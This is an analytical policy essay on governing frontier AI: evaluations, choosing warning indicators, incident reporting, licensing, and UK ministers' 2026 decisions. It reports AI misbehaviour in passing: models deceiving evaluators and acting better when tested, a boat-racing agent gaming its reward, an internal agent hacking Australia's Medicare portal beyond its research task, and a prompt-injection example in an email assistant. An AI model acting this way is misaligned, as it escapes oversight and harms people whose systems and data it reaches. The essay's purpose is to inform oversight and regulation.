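Tests can miss some of an AI system's abilities. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it perform significantly better, so anyone who tested it earlier would have underestimated it. Tests can also give false comfort if developers train their models to pass them. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that auditors keep some tests secret.

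A capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), cites work by Meinke and others showing that advanced models can strategically deceive their evaluators. It also describes dangerous-capability evaluations as central to understanding catastrophic risk, but criticises existing ones for testing single abilities in situations invented by researchers. This criticism is reasonable, because real accidents usually involve several abilities at once, in circumstances that no one thought to test.

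Until governments make external audits compulsory for highly capable models, a developer can decide which models outsiders test, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. The 2023 paper recommended that governments require such audits, although 13 of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Those 13 had knowledge that few outsiders could match.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the closest thing to the in-house team that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. It employs its own technical staff and has had much better access to AI systems than an ordinary customer. In 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By December 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, which a government would want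 to learn from someone other than the developer. But companies gave AISI this access voluntarily, and a company that sees no benefit in testing, or has something to hide, may not cooperate.

### Deciding what to watch for

No government can monitor everything, so Whittlestone also worked on how to choose what to monitor. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) criticizes surveys that ask experts when some advanced form of AI will arrive. The experts disagree widely, and a date does not tell anyone what to look out for in the meantime. Projects that tracked AI progress collected many indicators but did not establish which ones mattered most.

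Cremer and Whittlestone propose looking for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Choose an event to prepare for, and ask a varied group of experts what currently stands in its way. Each obstacle becomes a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a map with arrows between the milestones, to show where progress on one would allow progress on another.
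3. Pick out the milestones that lead to many others, or that block the only route to an important one. These are the canaries.

If the event is large-scale manipulation of voters by AI, regulators would first ask people who run online political campaigns what limits them. The campaigners might reply that people stop talking to automated accounts once they notice the accounts are not human. Language researchers and specialists in how children learn to speak could then map the abilities that a more convincing program would need. If many of those abilities turned out to depend on analysing the emotional tone of a message, regulators would know to follow research on that kind of analysis.

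For their second example, Cremer and Whittlestone used Cremer's interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They identified three possible canaries: forming abstract representations whose parts can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions. They drew this map themselves, without the group discussion meant to make the method reliable, and *Artificial Canaries* presents it only as an illustration.

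The approach is sensible, but language models have since made it harder to apply. Chatbots learned to hold long, convincing conversations largely through general improvements to large models rather than by reaching a series of separate milestones. It is also hard to say when, or whether, a system acquired something like "flexible memory". A canary is only useful if people can tell when it has been triggered, so each one needs a test, and the tests have the weaknesses already described. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge two further problems: one breakthrough might follow another too quickly for anyone to prepare, and a good map of what AI lacks could help researchers to supply it.

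*Artificial Canaries* also has a democratic purpose that the other papers mostly lack. It argues that warnings should reach the public early enough for citizens' panels to debate a technology before companies release it. The people a technology affects should help decide its future, and perhaps also which events to worry about.

Two other papers deal with places where warnings might be missing. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) examines a technique in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such systems can find unwelcome shortcuts. One agent, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, drove in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. These systems may also make so many small decisions that nobody can review them all. The paper adds that if agents could learn in private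 simulations and then transfer their skills to the real world, there would be "fewer public warning signs" before a new system appeared. That would be a problem for any scheme that depends on published research and products on sale.

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Whittlestone and two colleagues sorted research and media documents by the kind of AI system and the technique behind it. They found that safety research concentrated on certain kinds of AI and did too little to anticipate new ones. A government that takes its list of dangers from existing safety research will have the same blind spots.

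### When something has already gone wrong

Forecasts and tests will miss some harms. This is the argument for incident reporting, a system for telling a public body when AI has caused harm or nearly done so. Aviation and medicine have long had such systems. CLTR made the argument for Britain in *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane. He is its only named author, so it is better evidence of CLTR's position than of Whittlestone's own contribution. However, monitoring cases of harm had already been one of the pilot projects in her paper with Clark, and in 2023 she co-wrote proposals for reporting duties on frontier developers.

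Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. The UK department responsible for AI had no up-to-date central picture of them. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* reported that he told the Guardian this left the government "blind". He recommended that the government first report failures in its own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. He said it should then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. CLTR followed this in September 2025 with a report on whether Britain was ready for AI security emergencies, which Whittaker summarised in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

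In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that nobody had put AI incident reporting into practice on a wide scale. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a California law has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. If a company's AI breaks into another country's systems, neither law requires the company to tell that country's government.

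Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct an incident in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

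The delay before senior officials knew about it had three parts, and different remedies apply to each.

| Stage | Time | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents by the developer |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days | A staffed contact point for AI incidents |

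OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. The first and longest delay was therefore a monitoring problem, which a duty to report would not fix, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The government caused the last delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours, and government staff then took several days to confirm the flaw and tell their superiors.

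The case also shows the limits of testing only what customers can buy. This agent was not for sale, and an outside body that examined only models nearing release might never have seen it. A test of hacking skill might have established that the agent could break into the portal, but finding out whether it would do so while researching medical spending requires testing its tendencies, which is harder. The 2023 paper's suggestion that models need checking before internal use looks well judged in hindsight.

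Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), his government plans to respond with a dedicated regulator and significant penalties for companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do this work, the same concern that led Whittlestone and Clark to argue for building up expertise early.

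### Were the 2021 predictions right?

Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting three things that would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Some governments have since adopted parts of it, so later events cannot fully test those predictions.

They predicted, first, that companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI that harmed others, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. This prediction is the hardest to judge, because plenty of AI products have done harm, but it is difficult to show that a company released one *because* nobody was monitoring it. Even the Medicare breach doesn't fit the prediction well, since OpenAI had not released the agent.

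The second prediction was that companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and that unpleasant surprises would lead to rushed, badly informed laws. The first part has held up well. OpenAI knew for at least four weeks that its agent had broken into an Australian government system before it told Australia. The second part is unproven in Australia, because the government commissioned a review before announcing its plans and does not expect to introduce legislation until 2027.

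Finally, they expected private companies to fill the gap by funding measurement that served their own commercial interests. Developers have become central to testing, as the authorship of the 2023 paper suggests, but charities and public bodies do it too. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 widely, ARC Evals, then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The prediction is about half right, and AISI's work is a large part of why it isn't more accurate.

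Whittlestone and Clark also worried that a government following their advice might set up a "measurement body" with no connection to decision-makers, which would then produce information nobody needs. To guard against this, they proposed pilot projects with a named official waiting for the results. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute when the Medicare email arrived, and the institute heard the news nine days later, at the same time as the prime minister's office. Even a well-connected institute can only pass on what it finds. A developer may read an alarming test result and carry on unless someone has the power to delay a release or demand changes.

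## How should frontier AI be regulated, and what has happened in the UK?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed ways for governments to regulate the most capable AI models from training onwards. Whittlestone was one of six lead authors among the paper's 24. According to a note under the names, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so any single sentence can't be assumed to be her personal view.

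### Which models, and why those?

The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Dangerous capabilities might include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or deceiving people to escape human control.

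The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before anyone knew what the next model could do. They thought no model in use in 2023 had reached this level. They left out narrow systems, even lethal ones such as a drug-discovery program that found more than 40,000 candidate poisons when researchers set it to look for them. People who build such systems know what they are building, so it is easier to hold them responsible under more targeted laws.

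The definition is awkward to apply, because a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules covered it. Some of the 24 co-authors preferred to cover any model that goes beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more computing power in training than any model already released. The paper says its definition is too imprecise for a law.

It gives three reasons why these models need their own rules. One is that capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as models grow, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly, though some researchers dispute that the jumps are real. Models can also gain abilities after release, when customers train them further or connect them to other software.

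Another problem is that safeguards fail once a model is in use. An email assistant might read a message that looks harmless to the user but contains disguised instructions to send the user's data to an attacker. Developers cannot simply remove every ability that someone might misuse, because writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing a company newsletter.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model that February, people posted it on several websites within a week. The paper's best argument for regulating development as well as use is that a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies.

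### From standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. Governments would bring together companies, researchers and consumer representatives to write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would be able to see what developers are doing through compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would also need ways to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to fines, bans and licences.

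Under the initial safety standards, developers test a model, outside experts check it, and monitoring continues after release. These steps largely follow those in Whittlestone's other 2023 paper, on model evaluation. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds a scale that links the results to a decision.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions |
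| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the model away from high-risk parties and monitor its use closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check who its customers are, and limit what they can do with it |
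| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The second row will cause the most argument. If testers find nothing, the model may be safe or the tests may be poor. A company waiting to sell its product will prefer to believe the model is safe, so someone outside the company has to be able to say that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

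A licence would provide that check. Under one version, a developer would need permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. Under a stricter version, the developer would also need permission to develop the model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally first. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in 2026 was internal, so a licence for release alone would not have covered it.

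The paper says that licences might have been excessive for the systems of 2023, and that they are warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. That condition is much closer to being met now. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

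Regulators would also need a simple way to tell which projects the rules cover. One option is a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, for example 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can calculate this in advance, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply.

A fixed threshold goes out of date, though. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would match one that had needed 10²⁶, but the rule would not cover it. The paper suggests using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

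People could also avoid the threshold by training a model in stages. If one group openly released a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another trained it further with 5 × 10²⁵, the result would exceed the limit although neither group had done so alone. Governments could respond by placing minimal conditions on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues make no definite recommendation on how to decide which models to regulate.

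### Would licences entrench the largest companies?

Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and other contributors worked at Microsoft and Cohere's research lab. These companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime that might keep smaller rivals out.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the paper and then published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in July 2023. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because people can use it for almost anything. Strict licensing, he said, would therefore leave full access to powerful models with governments and a few large companies, giving them enormous power over everyone else. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI and keep the technology widely available.

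The paper acknowledges much of this, listing the centralisation of power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture (in which an industry comes to control its own regulator) among the possible results of its proposals. It suggests subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop companies abusing their dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems as remedies. These would help, but a legislature could easily introduce licensing without them. Whittlestone's own earlier work also supports the objection, since she and Clarke warned in 2022 that AI could concentrate power.

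Anderljung and colleagues call the open release of models "an important public good", since it lowers costs and lets academics examine large models. They would still hold back potentially dangerous models until it was feasible to release them safely. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has released a patch. But a patch usually arrives within months, and nobody knows how long it would take to protect a society against a model that can design pathogens. For some models the delay might never end, and supporters of open release have good reason to ask who would decide when to release them.

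The paper's answer to the argument for regulating uses is more convincing. Governments can inspect hospitals and banks, but terrorists won't ask a regulator for approval before using a model. Rules about use would also miss abilities that nobody had discovered yet. But for harms such as biased hiring, the context matters more than the model, and the paper accepts that rules for particular sectors are valuable there. So Howard's approach is better for many everyday harms, but weakest for the catastrophic misuse that the paper is about.

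Legislators have so far adopted the less drastic parts of the proposal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the paper's example threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, and protects whistleblowers. Both laws require developers to report incidents, but neither requires them to get a licence.

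### Whittlestone's advice to the UK

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply a short list of principles in their own sectors, with no new law at first. Whittlestone had argued in a 2019 paper that such lists settle few practical questions. A general-purpose model also belongs to no particular sector, so each regulator may assume another is responsible for it.

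Whittlestone co-wrote evidence on AI governance for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Its three recommendations, listed in CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, were that Britain should support its regulators with a wider body of expertise that could spot gaps, work with other countries on shared risks, and consider that extreme risks may need "more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation". The last is cautiously worded, but it went against the white paper, which left rules to each sector.

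She was more specific in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, an August 2023 guide for policymakers written with researchers from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for technology and security (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). They noted that the government was promising light regulation at home while the prime minister talked about AI safety abroad, and thought this came from confusion about what the risks were. They warned that while experts disagreed, "the actors with the loudest voices", often in industry, would shape policy to suit themselves.

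The guide follows an AI system through three stages: design and training, first use, and long-term spread through society. This puts present harms and extreme risks in one framework, as Prunkl and Whittlestone had wanted. Its recommendations include that developers share more information about their models with regulators, that government systematically record and analyse incidents, and that frontier systems be assessed before release. It is milder on licensing than the frontier paper, asking ministers only to "explore" licences, registration and legal liability.

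Its most specific proposal is a set of "red lines" for critical infrastructure, under which autonomous agents would have no role in certain functions and humans would keep control of the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Unlike a principle, such a rule would let outsiders check whether a government had kept to it. But it is hard to decide where the line falls, for example whether an agent crosses it by repairing a power station's software without operating the station.

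Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, Whittlestone told TIME that the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies in July were a good starting point. She wanted the summit to go further, towards "meaningful accountability, oversight, not just relying on pinky promises from companies".

The Bletchley summit mostly produced more promises. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The guide had also asked the government to include people whom AI had already harmed, but more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained that the summit had shut out civil society. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits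 that each company would set for itself. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the US declined to sign the final declaration.

### From a promised law to emergency powers

Labour won the 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than a year later, it had not published a bill. By then, Whittlestone was writing about how to do safety policy when governments are not interested.

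CLTR's report on AI emergencies (September 2025) tried to shape the missing bill. According to Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that voluntary safeguards were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted a bill that would require companies to report serious incidents and let ministers demand information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Drawing on the Covid-19 pandemic, CLTR also asked for regular exercises with the leading AI companies and a national AI security strategy like the one Britain has for biological threats.

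Britain has some emergency powers. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers pointed to very general laws such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but said there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". A new power would also have limits, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Ministers could probably cut off a model's British customers, but that would do little against an agent attacking a British hospital from a server abroad. To stop such an attack, they would need the developer's cooperation, which is a good reason to hold the exercises in advance.

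CLTR published a report on loss of control in February 2026. That month, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government's AI risk register already included loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Listing these scenarios is a start, but it doesn't give anyone the power to act on them.

### What ministers have accepted and refused

A run of incidents involving AI agents put pressure on ministers in autumn 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a committee chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Buyers told Breese that this overstated the law, because developers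 who train on unlicensed material risk being sued but are not forbidden to train.

The tone had changed by October, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents caused by agents, and said ministers might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to get near misses reported.

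The government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest measure to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, instead saw a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both could be right, since a loosely worded clause can be used modestly at first and more broadly later. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

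MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted far more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports or halt a release. They also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Whittlestone or CLTR had asked for measures that would fill many of these gaps.

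On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. Constantin reports that Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. The status of the main recommendations was then as follows:

| Recommendation | Source | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise to support regulators and spot gaps | CLTR | Largely adopted: AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, though it is not a regulator |
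| Cross-cutting rules for extreme risks | CLTR | Refused as a frontier AI law |
| International cooperation | CLTR | Adopted, but with no binding agreement |
| Systematic collection of incidents | Janjeva and colleagues | Partly adopted: ministers are pursuing it for cyber incidents |
| Assessment before release | Janjeva and colleagues | Partly adopted: AISI tests models if companies agree |
| Red lines for critical infrastructure | Janjeva and colleagues | Absent from the plans Narayan announced in October |
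| Licensing, registration and liability | Janjeva and colleagues | No licensing; MPs still found liability inadequate |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | Gevao, summarising CLTR | Not adopted: MPs listed the power to halt a release as missing |

Plenty of other people were asking for the same things, so the adopted recommendations are not evidence of Whittlestone's influence.

Reynolds worried most that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed its own law. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, as Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

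Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They suggested applying rules to the models available in a country, wherever the developer is based, because companies want to keep their customers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, says that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. The disagreement is largely about bargaining power. The EU's rules have not driven the leading developers away, but the EU's market is several times the size of Britain's.

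The fear that AISI would lose access to models is harder to dismiss, because the government would then know less about the most dangerous ones, and Whittlestone has argued since 2021 that it needs to know more. But if companies can withdraw their cooperation whenever ministers propose to regulate them, relying on promises gives them a veto over the law. The October amendment may show how real the threat is. If it gives ministers the power to inspect foreign developers, and those developers keep selling to Britain and sharing models with AISI, Reynolds will have a much weaker case.
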